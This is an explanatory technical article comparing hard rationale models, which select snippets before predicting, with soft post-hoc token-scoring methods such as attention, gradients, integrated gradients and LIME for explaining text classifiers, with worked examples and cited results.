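# Hard and soft rationale models: explaining a text classifier by selecting snippets or by scoring tokens

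## What hard and soft rationale models are

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a label without indicating which words led to it. A rationale is a part of the input text offered as the reason for the label. A hard rationale model first selects a few snippets as the rationale, then predicts the label from those snippets alone. In a soft rationale model, the classifier uses the whole text, and every word gets a score for its importance.

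Hard and soft rationale models can look the same on a screen because both usually highlight words. They differ in what the classifier received as input when it produced the label, which affects how much anyone can rely on the highlighting.

### One review, explained both ways

The review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" has nine words and is labeled positive. Before a classifier can process it, software splits the text into tokens, the units the model works on. A token can be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a longer word. BERT, a 2018 neural language model that much of the research here relies on, breaks some words into fragments, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, added up the fragments' attention scores to get one score per word. In the example, every word is one token.

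A hard rationale model has two parts. The selector reads all nine tokens and outputs a mask, which is a string of zeros and ones with one digit per token. For this review the mask could be 000000111, which keeps "acting is superb" and drops the rest. The predictor receives those three words, never the other six, and outputs "positive". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the arrangement as

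$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

where $x$ is the text, $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ is the predictor, and $\odot$ multiplies each token by its digit in the mask, so that a zero blanks the token out. The selector need not work in zeros and ones throughout. In the standard design, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe it, the selector first gives each token a probability, and the program then draws the zeros and ones from those probabilities. The model still counts as hard, because the predictor gets either the token or a blank.

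A soft method starts from an ordinary classifier that reads all nine words. Its output is a list of real numbers, one per token. With some methods a number can be negative, which marks a word that counted against the label. Here are the two kinds of output side by side (the soft scores are fictional and only show the format):

| | the | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
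| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft score | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The soft scores include −0.30 for "thin", information that the mask lacks. If the scores are right, the criticism of the plot pulled the classifier towards "negative", but the praise outweighed it. The hard model's predictor never received "thin", but its selector did because it had to read the whole review to make its selection.

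### Where the terms come from

"Rationale" originally meant text that people marked. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators of film reviews to highlight phrases that gave a reason to see the film or avoid it. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 reviews and marked about eight or nine phrases in each. To get more training value out of each review, the team made a copy for every highlighted phrase, with that phrase removed. They then trained a support vector machine (an older, simpler kind of classifier) to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. These rationales were extra training data that recorded people's reasons for their own labels, and were not meant to explain the classifier.

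Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made selection part of the model. A selector tags each word yes or no, and a predictor uses only the words tagged yes. The two parts are trained together on texts and ratings, without human rationales. In their example, a beer review gives the beer's look five stars, and the model should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They require a rationale to be short and coherent, and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. "Acting is superb" would meet both requirements.

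Jacovi and Goldberg object to the term "rationale", partly because it now has several meanings and partly because it suggests a human-like intention behind the selection. They use "highlight" instead, but most papers on hard models have kept "rationale".

The terms "hard" and "soft" have a separate history in work on attention, a neural network component that computes a weight for each part of the input. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built two versions of an image-captioning program. For each word of the caption, the soft version blends all regions of the image in proportion to their weights. The hard version treats the weights as probabilities, draws one region at random and uses only that region. Lei and colleagues described their own word selection as related to this random draw.

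The division became standard for text with *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each label. It reports results for models with hard selection and models with soft scores in separate tables. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the hard models as "inherently faithful", provided that the selector and predictor are independent of each other, so they scored those rationales only for agreement with the human marks. For the soft scores, they also ran two tests of whether the highlighted words had influenced the prediction. The two tables share only the task performance column and use different measures of agreement with people, so they don't show whether hard or soft explanations are better.

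The names of the two parts vary between papers, which can confuse readers. "Encoder" means the predictor in Lei and colleagues but the selector in ERASER. Newer papers have added other names, such as "proposal network" in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025). The approach as a whole is called select-then-predict, rationale extraction or selective rationalization.

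| Source | Part that selects | Part that predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | generator | encoder |
| DeYoung and colleagues | encoder | decoder |
| Jain and colleagues | extractor | classifier |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | selector | predictor |
| Liu and colleagues | generator | predictor |

### Discrete or continuous, built in or added afterwards

The terms "hard" and "soft" tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is whether the explanation selects tokens or gives each token a degree of importance. The second is whether the label depends on the explanation or the explanation is computed after the label. These distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

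| | The label depends on the explanation | Someone computes the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete (tokens in or out) | select-then-predict | top-scoring tokens of a post-hoc method |
| Continuous (a score per token) | attention weights | gradient scores |

Select-then-predict is the hard model of the running example. A different mask would give the predictor different words, and the label could change.

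The classifier also uses attention weights in its prediction, but this is evidently not enough to make a score a reliable explanation of that prediction. The classifier turns each of the nine tokens into a vector, multiplies each vector by its weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sum. The weight on "superb" may not reflect the importance of that word alone, because the network mixes information between positions before applying the weights, so the vector at position nine may also hold traces of "thin" and "but". Jain and colleagues conclude that a heatmap of such weights over the original words is misleading.

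Gradient scores are post-hoc, meaning they are calculated after the prediction, on a model not built to explain itself. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one token's input vector changed very slightly. Calculating gradients doesn't change the label the classifier gives the review. Post-hoc methods are appealing in practice because they work on a finished model and so generally don't affect its performance, as *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out.

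The top-scoring tokens of a post-hoc method are the easiest of the four to misread. DeYoung and colleagues needed such lists to test soft scores, so they kept the highest-scoring tokens of each text, as many as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset. If that number is three, the best single tokens in the fictional scores above are "superb", "acting" and "but", and the best run of three neighbouring tokens is "acting is superb". That run is exactly what the hard model passed to its predictor, so a user who sees only the highlighting cannot tell the two explanations apart. But the classifier explained by the post-hoc method also read "thin" and "but", and its label may have depended on them.

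Jain and colleagues turn such a list into a real hard rationale by training a second classifier that receives only the top-scoring snippets. The second classifier then bases its prediction on "Acting is superb" alone. The first classifier, which supplied the scores, remains as opaque as before.

Some newer designs don't fit neatly into the grid. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) trained a single network that outputs the label and, in the same pass, a score between 0 and 1 for each token and each possible label. The label does not depend on these scores, because the classifying part always uses the complete text. They consider this an advantage, since the rationale then explains the classification and cannot determine it. The design therefore belongs with the gradient scores on the grid, even though it produces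 its scores at the same time as the label.

Surveys disagree on which methods are self-explaining and which are post-hoc, so these labels are not much help here. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) calls a method self-explaining if the explanation emerges from the prediction process and post-hoc if it takes an extra operation, and it lists gradient scores under both. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) divides methods by access to the model's internals. This puts gradients under self-explaining and extractive rationales under post-hoc, nearly the reverse of the grid above. It is safer to classify a method by which tokens the predictor received.

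The soft, post-hoc kind is now the default. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats a score for every token as the most common form of "highlight explanation" and notes that such explanations typically come from post-hoc techniques that require no retraining. Unless a recent paper mentions a separate predictor, its highlighted words probably come from a model that received the full text.

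### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, because many had blurred them or had not said which one they meant.

Their clearest case of plausibility without faithfulness is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier's label is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. On the film review, it might highlight "acting" and "plot" beside a correct "positive". Users would do well with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether to trust the label, but the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier chose it. User success is therefore poor evidence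 of faithfulness, and so is the opinion of someone who finds the highlights reasonable.

A milder version has appeared in real language models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explain a decision by editing the text so that their own decision changes. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were closer to the words people consider important but less faithful, which in that experiment means less successful at changing the model's decision. Larger models did better on both, so the two properties do not always conflict.

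Researchers usually estimate an explanation's plausibility by its overlap with human annotations, but this overlap reveals little about the model. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) treats medical experts' rationales as highly plausible explanations of a cancer diagnosis and separately tests whether they are faithful to the classifier. The distinction also matters outside research. In legal work, an unfaithful explanation can give the appearance of principled reasoning while concealing a biased pattern, according to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

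Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger definition. Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg ask that it reflect the model's reasoning process, and they expect any explanation to do this only to a degree. When a hard model's selector passes on "acting is superb", the weaker definition seems easy to meet, at least for the predictor, which received no other words. The stronger definition also covers how the predictor got from those words to "positive" and why the selector left out "thin".

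## Decide what the explanation must guarantee

Researchers call hard rationale models faithful because of a short argument about their design. The argument needs no experiment, only three premises:

1. Once training is over, the predictor's output depends only on its input.
2. That input is the text with a blank in place of every unselected token.
3. The blank is the same whichever token it replaces.

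It follows that, as long as the mask stays the same, changing an unselected token cannot change the output. Let $h = m_s(x)$ be the mask that the selector produces for the text $x$, and let $x'$ be a text that differs from $x$ only at unselected positions. Then

$$h \odot x = h \odot x' \quad\text{and therefore}\quad m_p(h \odot x) = m_p(h \odot x')$$

For the film review, the predictor receives six blanks and "acting is superb" whether the fourth word is "thin", "long" or "brilliant".

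This property is usually called "certification of exclusion", a term from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). It means that any unselected part of the input is certain to contribute nothing to the prediction. Later papers, such as *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), repeat the definition almost word for word.

When the predictor receives only the snippet, only tokens in the snippet can have contributed to the prediction, as Jain and colleagues say. This doesn't guarantee that all of them did. A predictor that receives "acting is superb" might react to "superb" alone. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) therefore goes further than the argument supports when it states that the selected features are the ones the predictor actually used.

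The value of the guarantee also depends on how much the selector leaves out. A selector that keeps the whole text satisfies all three premises but excludes nothing. Jain and colleagues found that two earlier hard models tended to select either everything or nothing, so they capped the length of the rationale. They kept 30% of their film reviews, which average 728 tokens, so for a typical review the guarantee narrows the source of the prediction to about 220 tokens but does not show which of them mattered.

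### Where the guarantee stops

The argument assumes that the mask stays the same, but when someone edits a review and submits it again, the selector runs again too. Here is what could happen if the reviewer had chosen a different word for the plot (the masks and probabilities are fictional):

| Fourth word | Mask | Predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin | 000000111 | acting is superb | positive, 0.93 |
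| brilliant, with the old mask | 000000111 | acting is superb | positive, 0.93 |
| brilliant, with a new mask | 011100000 | plot is brilliant | positive, 0.97 |
| atrocious, with a new mask | 011100000 | plot is atrocious | negative, 0.88 |

Certification of exclusion covers only the second row. In the last two rows, a word outside the original rationale changes the output, and in the last row it flips the label. The fourth word therefore already mattered in the original input, because it influenced the selector. The guarantee covers only the predictor, not the whole system.

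This is a serious gap when someone wants to show that a model did not use a piece of information. Jain and colleagues give gender as an example of a sensitive feature that a model might exploit unnoticed. Suppose a hard model screens job applications, and its rationales never contain a word that reveals the applicant's gender. The predictor never received those words, but the selector did, and it may pick weaker sentences from women's applications than from men's. To rule this out, an auditor would have to swap the gendered words and run both the selector and the predictor again.

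Jacovi and Goldberg list claims that a reader could reasonably make about highlighted text, such as that it includes all the information behind the decision. In their view, the select-then-predict design guarantees none of these claims, because the selector may determine the label before it picks any words. The argument for exclusion still holds, because it doesn't concern the selector. But most people who look at a highlight want to understand the model's decision, and they need more than exclusion for that.

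### Conditions on the design

Even the narrow guarantee holds only for some designs, because a model can output a list of selected words and still let the other words affect its prediction.

**The predictor has to start again from the raw words.** Dai and Goebel do this by replacing the embedding of every unselected token with zeros before running the rest of the predictor. Embeddings are the vectors that the network looks up for each token before it mixes any of them. The network adds information about word positions after this step, so the predictor can still tell where the gaps are. Exclusion therefore covers swapping one unselected word for another, but not inserting or deleting one, which would shift the positions of the selected words.

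The model in *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) breaks this condition. It is a single BERT-style network that discards tokens partway through. The early layers gather information from every token, the middle layers apply masks of zeros and ones, and the later layers process only the tokens that remain. The selection is as discrete as in any hard model, but the surviving vectors already contain information from the discarded words. So does the special classification token, which the model never discards. Jiang and colleagues want a rationale to support the prediction, not to produce it, and they openly accept that the prediction relies on the full text. Their design avoids some of the training problems of two-part models.

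**The mask has to be exactly zero or one.** If "thin" had a weight of 0.01 instead of zero, its vector would be a hundred times shorter but would point in the same direction, and a later layer could scale it up again. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) conjectures that BERT stores most of the information about a word's identity in the angle of its vector, which scaling doesn't change.

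Training also tends to keep soft weights above zero. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example with two sentences, one more informative than the other. With soft weights, the error is usually lowest when both sentences have some weight, because the predictor then has more information. In the example, the less informative sentence gets the larger weight.

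Soft values are fine during training, as long as the mask is hard when the model makes its predictions. The same paper trains a second predictor on softly weighted text to help the selector learn, then discards it. Dai and Goebel also compute soft values, but round them to zero or one before applying them to the text.

**The predictor must receive nothing computed from the full text except the selected snippets.** Independence between the snippet selector and the predictor, which DeYoung and colleagues assume, would ensure this. In their simplest hard models, the two share no parameters.

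That is stricter than exclusion requires. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same encoder for both the selector and the classifier. The encoder runs first on the whole text, so that the selector can choose words, and then on the selected words alone to produce the label. The shared weights reflect full texts seen in training, but they contain no information about the unselected words of the review being classified. Sharing weights is therefore compatible with exclusion, though reusing vectors from the first run would not be, because they are computed from the whole review.

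Some tasks have a second input that the guarantee doesn't cover. In two of the datasets that Jain and colleagues used, the model answers a question about a passage. The selector picks snippets only from the passage, and the predictor always receives the full question. The predictor therefore can't use the rest of the passage, but its answer may depend heavily on how the question is worded.

These conditions are easy to overlook with large language models, which can quote evidence fluently. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes a system, built on a model with 27 billion parameters, that assigns Reddit posts one of four levels of suicide risk and extracts supporting phrases. Every phrase is copied exactly from the post, so the system cannot invent evidence. But the part that picks the phrases receives a provisional risk level along with the post, and the part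 that sets the level can use text outside the phrases. For posts at the lowest level, the system returns no phrases at all, even though it used text from the post to assign that level. The paper accordingly claims "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness". Exact quotation usefully guarantees that the phrases appear in the post, but they may not be what determined the risk level.

### Why soft scores lack it

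The best-known objection to soft scores, already raised against attention weights, is that the vector at a word's position, called a contextual embedding, also contains information about other words. BERT and most current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer recomputes the vector at every position by combining the vectors at many positions. In BERT, a layer can draw on every position in the text, and each later layer combines vectors that are already mixed.

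Brunner and colleagues tried to measure the mixing. They ran 408 short texts through BERT, estimated how much each internal vector would change if each input token changed slightly, and converted these estimates into shares. The median share of a vector's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. For 30% of the vectors in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the vector's own.

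A simple linear mapping could still identify the original token from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time, and most of the context came from nearby words. A heatmap may therefore point to roughly the right area of a text and still be wrong about individual words. The mixing is part of the architecture, but the exact shares are less certain because the estimate relies on gradients and this BERT wasn't trained as a classifier.

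Attention weights have a further weakness in long texts. Each attention unit in BERT computes a weighted sum of vectors, one per token, each containing 64 numbers. When a text has appreciably more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between tokens without changing the sum. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights then give exactly the same output. A large weight on "superb" might be only one of many that would give the same prediction.

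These objections apply less to gradient scores, because they measure the effect of changing the input token itself, before the classifier mixes it with other tokens. But gradient scores still can't guarantee that a low-scoring word played no part in the prediction, because the classifier read every word. A score near zero for "but" means that a tiny change to its vector would barely affect the output, though replacing the word altogether might affect it a great deal.

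Some researchers think exclusion is the wrong requirement. Brinner and Zarrieß, whose classifier always reads the complete text, train its token scores by feeding partly blanked texts back into the same network. They reward scores that let the network recover the right label from the highlighted parts but not from the rest. They never train the classifier to do better on the blanked texts, so the scores have to adapt to the classifier. This is a reasonable argument for faithfulness, but it depends on how the network behaves with altered texts. The network may be able to predict the label from the highlighted words alone without having relied on them when it read the whole text.

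Soft scores can still help build a hard model, as in FRESH, the two-classifier method of Jain and colleagues. The scores need not be faithful to the model they came from. Poor scores may lead to a poor selection, but they don't weaken the guarantee, because the second classifier still receives only the selected snippets.

### What stays unexplained

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why the selector chose a particular rationale or how the predictor gets from that rationale to a label. They also note that the method cannot shorten or extend the rationale afterwards. The predictor can be as complex as its builders like, which can help accuracy, but the network inside a hard model is then as opaque as any other, even though its input is smaller.

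The predictor's input also doesn't have to make sense. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the selector passed on only a full stop from a beer review, and the predictor correctly output "positive". Exclusion held perfectly, since the predictor saw nothing else, but it had learned to treat the full stop as a sign of a positive review, which is a form of encoding.

Leaving words out can also remove context that the predictor needs. *Why do you think that?* (2020) describes a model that selects whole sentences and achieves faithfulness by omitting everything else. If the selected sentence is "It is superb", the predictor can't tell what "it" refers to. The paper also raises the concern that an attacker could exploit the missing context, and it recommends always showing the selected sentences within the full text. That is good advice, but readers then see context that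 the predictor didn't have, and may think the prediction was better founded than it was.

### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

How much these gaps matter depends on how someone intends to use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice from it.

Someone who disputes a hard model's decision, perhaps in a legal setting, can object that the selector ignored something important or that the selected words don't justify the predictor's outcome. Exclusion helps with the first objection. If the rationale is "acting is superb", the predictor certainly never received the criticism of the plot. It is much harder to establish that something played no role in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder in which the model highlights only the word "nice". If someone claims that the product's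 sturdiness was not important to the decision, nobody can check this from the highlight, because the passages about sturdiness may have influenced the selector. Settling this kind of dispute requires a guarantee about the whole system, and exclusion provides one only for the predictor.

The hard design is most useful for debugging, because it separates the selector from the predictor and so helps a developer find which part to fix. If the model calls the film review negative after selecting "the plot is", the selection looks wrong. If it selects "acting is superb" and still outputs "negative", the fault is in the predictor. A model that reads the full text and then scores its tokens has no such boundary between its parts. With the hard design, the developer can also choose a snippet by hand and check what the predictor does with it. But the diagnosis is correct only if the selector just picks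 the snippet and leaves the label to the predictor. If the selector has already settled the label, an apparent mistake by the predictor may have started in the selector.

People who take advice from a model don't know the right answer. They may trust the model and use the highlight to learn which part of the text is relevant, as a doctor might with a long patient record. Or they may use the highlight to judge the model, and trust it less if the highlight falls on punctuation and words like "the". Both uses work only if the highlighted words influenced the label through their meaning. Excluding the other words doesn't establish that, and it may not be necessary. For someone who only wants supporting evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg propose predict-select-verify, which labels the full text first and then finds a snippet that leads the same predictor to the same label.

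## Score tokens after the prediction

Most soft methods take a trained classifier and score the tokens in its input. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so its accuracy stays the same and the explanation applies to the model already in use. The scores also rank the tokens, so a reader can look at the top three and then the top ten without any new computation. FRESH, by contrast, fixes the length of its rationale in advance.

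"Importance" has no single meaning for a neural network. The main methods measure different things and can give the same word very different scores. They also need different amounts of computation, which researchers usually count in passes. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output to calculate gradients, as in training.

### Attention weights

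Attention weights are only partly post-hoc. The classifier uses them to predict the label, and only the step that turns them into one score per token comes afterwards. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has a weight for each pair of tokens. The nine-word film review therefore has 11,664 weights, not counting those for BERT's special tokens.

Jain and colleagues use only the second-to-last layer, averaging over its heads the weights that the special classification token gives to each word. Sun uses the last attention layer and averages the weights that a token receives from all the other tokens. Both recipes are reasonable, but they can rank the same words differently, and the prediction is no basis for choosing between them. Other recipes don't suit the model. Most large language models let a token draw only on earlier tokens, and *Hessian-Enhanced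 Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that averages that ignore this can give importance to tokens with no causal connection to the output.

Attention scores require access to the model's internals but almost no extra computation. But some fast software never stores the full table of attention weights, and the program must then recompute them, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025).

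### Gradients

In standard BERT a token's embedding has 768 numbers, each with its own gradient, and these also have to become one score. One option is to take their overall size, which is never negative. Another is gradient × input, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_j e_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,j}}$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, usually the probability or log-probability of the label, and $e_{t,j}$ is the $j$th number in the embedding of token $t$. The score can be negative. In a linear model, it would be the token's exact contribution because the output is a sum of inputs times coefficients, but in a neural network it is an extrapolation from a single point.

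Both versions need one forward and one backward pass. That is partly why *ABLE* (2026), which uses token scores to compare language models, relies on gradient × input.

The best-known weakness of gradients is that they vanish where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. Similarly, if "superb" has made a classifier almost certain that a film review is positive, the word's gradient can be close to zero because small changes to its embedding barely change the output.

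### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to start from a neutral input, called the baseline, and turn it into the real input in small steps. The program calculates the gradient at every step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

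where $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the share of the way from one to the other. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average of 0.5 times the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Users can check this sum, and if it is off, they need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

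Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings for text, while *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* uses padding tokens, which software adds to make texts equally long. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice an open research question. Every score is relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline can change how the tokens rank.

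How a token's many numbers are combined into one score also matters. The mask optimization paper ran integrated gradients on a BERT classifier of film reviews and then removed the top-scoring words. The probability of the correct label fell by 0.528 on average when each score was the sum of the token's numbers, but by only 0.274 when it was their overall size. The overall size discards the sign, so words that count against the label can end up near the top.

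### LIME and other ways of removing words

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, doesn't look inside the model at all. It works in four steps:

1. Make copies of the text with different words blanked out.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. The usual version gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
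4. Use the formula's coefficients as the scores.

A nine-word review has 512 possible copies, counting the original and the empty text. A review of several hundred words has too many to run, so LIME takes a sample, and the sampling rules vary widely. The mask optimization paper used 50 copies per review, each made by picking 5–13% of the tokens at random and blanking them along with the three tokens after each. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same idea with 32 to 256 copies and remove each part of the text with a probability of one half. Fifty outputs can't determine several hundred coefficients, so the fit needs a further assumption. *ContextCite* assumes that only a few parts of the text matter much, which lets it learn a usable formula from a small number of copies.

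Two other methods also need only the model's outputs. Occlusion removes one token or short span at a time and records the change in the output. Shapley sampling starts from an empty text, adds the tokens back in random order, and averages each token's effect over many orders. With the 25 orders used in the mask optimization paper, a 500-token text needs about 12,500 forward passes.

| Method | Access to the model | Cost for a text of $n$ tokens |
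|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | internal weights | almost nothing beyond the prediction |
| Gradient, gradient × input | gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | usually 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | outputs only | about $n$ forward passes |
| LIME | outputs only | 1 forward pass per copy |
| Shapley sampling | outputs only | about $n$ forward passes per order |

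### Two words with different scores

An invented model small enough to work out by hand shows how these methods can disagree. It reads the phrase "not bad" and calculates

$$z = 4ab - a - 2b$$

where $a$ is 1 if "not" is present and $b$ is 1 if "bad" is present. The model calls the phrase positive if $z$ is above zero. There are only four possible inputs:

| Words present | $a$ | $b$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
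| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each word alone counts as negative, but together they are positive, as in English.

The gradient for "not" is $4b - 1$, and for "bad" it is $4a - 2$. When both words are present, these are 3 and 2. Gradient × input gives the same scores because both inputs are 1. Occlusion also gives 3 and 2, since deleting "not" lowers $z$ from 1 to −2 and deleting "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1.

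**Linear fit.** Suppose LIME uses all four inputs with equal weights. The coefficient for "not" is then the average of $z$ with the word minus the average without it, which is $0 - (-1) = 1$. For "bad", both averages are −0.5, so the coefficient is 0. The fitted formula is $-1 + a$, which is wrong by 1 for all four inputs because a linear formula can't make one word's effect depend on the other.

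**Integrated gradients.** This method averages each gradient as $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 (the empty phrase) to 1 ("not bad"). The average of $4b - 1$ gives $a$ a score of 1, and the average of $4a - 2$ gives $b$ a score of 0. These scores add up to 1, the difference in the model's output between "not bad" and the empty phrase, whereas the plain gradients add up to 5.

The gradient gives "bad" a score of 2 and the equal-weight fit gives it 0, and neither is a mistake. The gradient measures how $z$ changes for this phrase if "bad" changes while "not" stays. The equal-weight fit measures the average effect of "bad" over all four inputs. "Bad" lowers $z$ by 2 without "not" and raises it by 2 with "not", so the average is zero even though the model did not ignore "bad".

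LIME's scores can also change with its settings. If each missing word cuts a copy's weight to a third, the fit gives scores of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. As the weight on copies with missing words shrinks further, the scores approach the gradient's 3 and 2.

Integrated gradients and averages over contexts match here, but they don't always. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while a Shapley method, which averages over contexts, splits it equally. They say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

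### From scores to a snippet

To highlight a snippet, someone has to decide which scores are high enough. In the fictional scores for the film review, "superb" had 0.61, "acting" 0.15, "but" 0.12 and "thin" −0.30. The usual rules are these:

- **Top-k** keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are. If the rule ignores signs, the top three words of the review include "thin" instead of "but", and the highlight mixes evidence for the label with evidence against it.
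- **Best span** adds up the scores of every run of $k$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the run with the highest total. This is easier to read, but can include words with low scores.
- **Threshold** keeps every token above a fixed score, so the length varies with the text. A threshold of 0.1 keeps three words of the review and 0.2 keeps only "superb".

A threshold that suits one method may be useless for another, because the two methods' scores have different scales. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a rule that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, this rule would keep an average of 8 words with one method's scores and 62 with another's.

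The best snippet length also varies from text to text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, therefore choose the scoring method, snippet length and snippet type separately for each text. They score the tokens with six methods, form candidate snippets, mask each one, and keep the one whose removal changes the model's output most. To save time, they try lengths in steps of 2% of the text rather than trying every length, which made the search about seven times faster on long texts. If snippets are capped at 20% of the text, the search still takes roughly 120 forward passes per text (six methods × ten lengths × two snippet types), on top of the scoring.

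In one example, "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed length of 20% highlighted only "incredibly". The method that chooses the length for each text, capped at 40%, highlighted "incredibly dull". Across four datasets, choosing every setting separately for each text gave the best results on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the predicted probability falls when the snippet is removed. On a reading comprehension dataset, the normalized score rose from 0.47 for the best fixed setting to 0.69. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method picks snippets by almost the same measure. On sufficiency, which tests whether the snippet alone supports the prediction, the method did worse than the best fixed setting on all four datasets.

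This rule can fail, as it does with the "not bad" model. Removing "not" changes $z$ by 3, removing "bad" changes it by 2, and removing both changes it by only 1. The rule would therefore highlight "not" and reject the full phrase, even though the model predicts "negative" from "not" alone.

### Searching for a mask

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid scoring words first and selecting them later. Their method, from the mask optimization paper, searches directly for a mask that suits a finished classifier. The mask values $\lambda$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during the search, which allows the program to improve them with gradients. It blends the text $x$ with padding $b$ to make two complementary versions:

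$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b, \qquad \tilde{x}^c = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda b$$

The first version mostly keeps the highlighted words and the second mostly keeps the rest. The search then minimizes

$$-L(\tilde{x}) + L(\tilde{x}^c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

where $L$ is the log-probability of the label. The first two terms reward a mask whose highlighted words support the label while the remaining words don't. $\Omega_\lambda$ penalizes large masks, and $\Omega_\sigma$ encourages neighbouring words to have similar values, so that the result consists of phrases. The classifier's own weights never change.

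The final mask is still a list of continuous scores. To make it discrete, the paper keeps the highest-scoring words and predicts how many to keep with a small regression model fitted to human annotations of other reviews. It treats all the methods in its comparison this way. The results for BERT on film reviews include:

| Method | Word overlap with people | Span overlap with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
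|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask optimization | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.415 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.496 | 0.047 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.528 | 0.048 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.728 | −0.015 |

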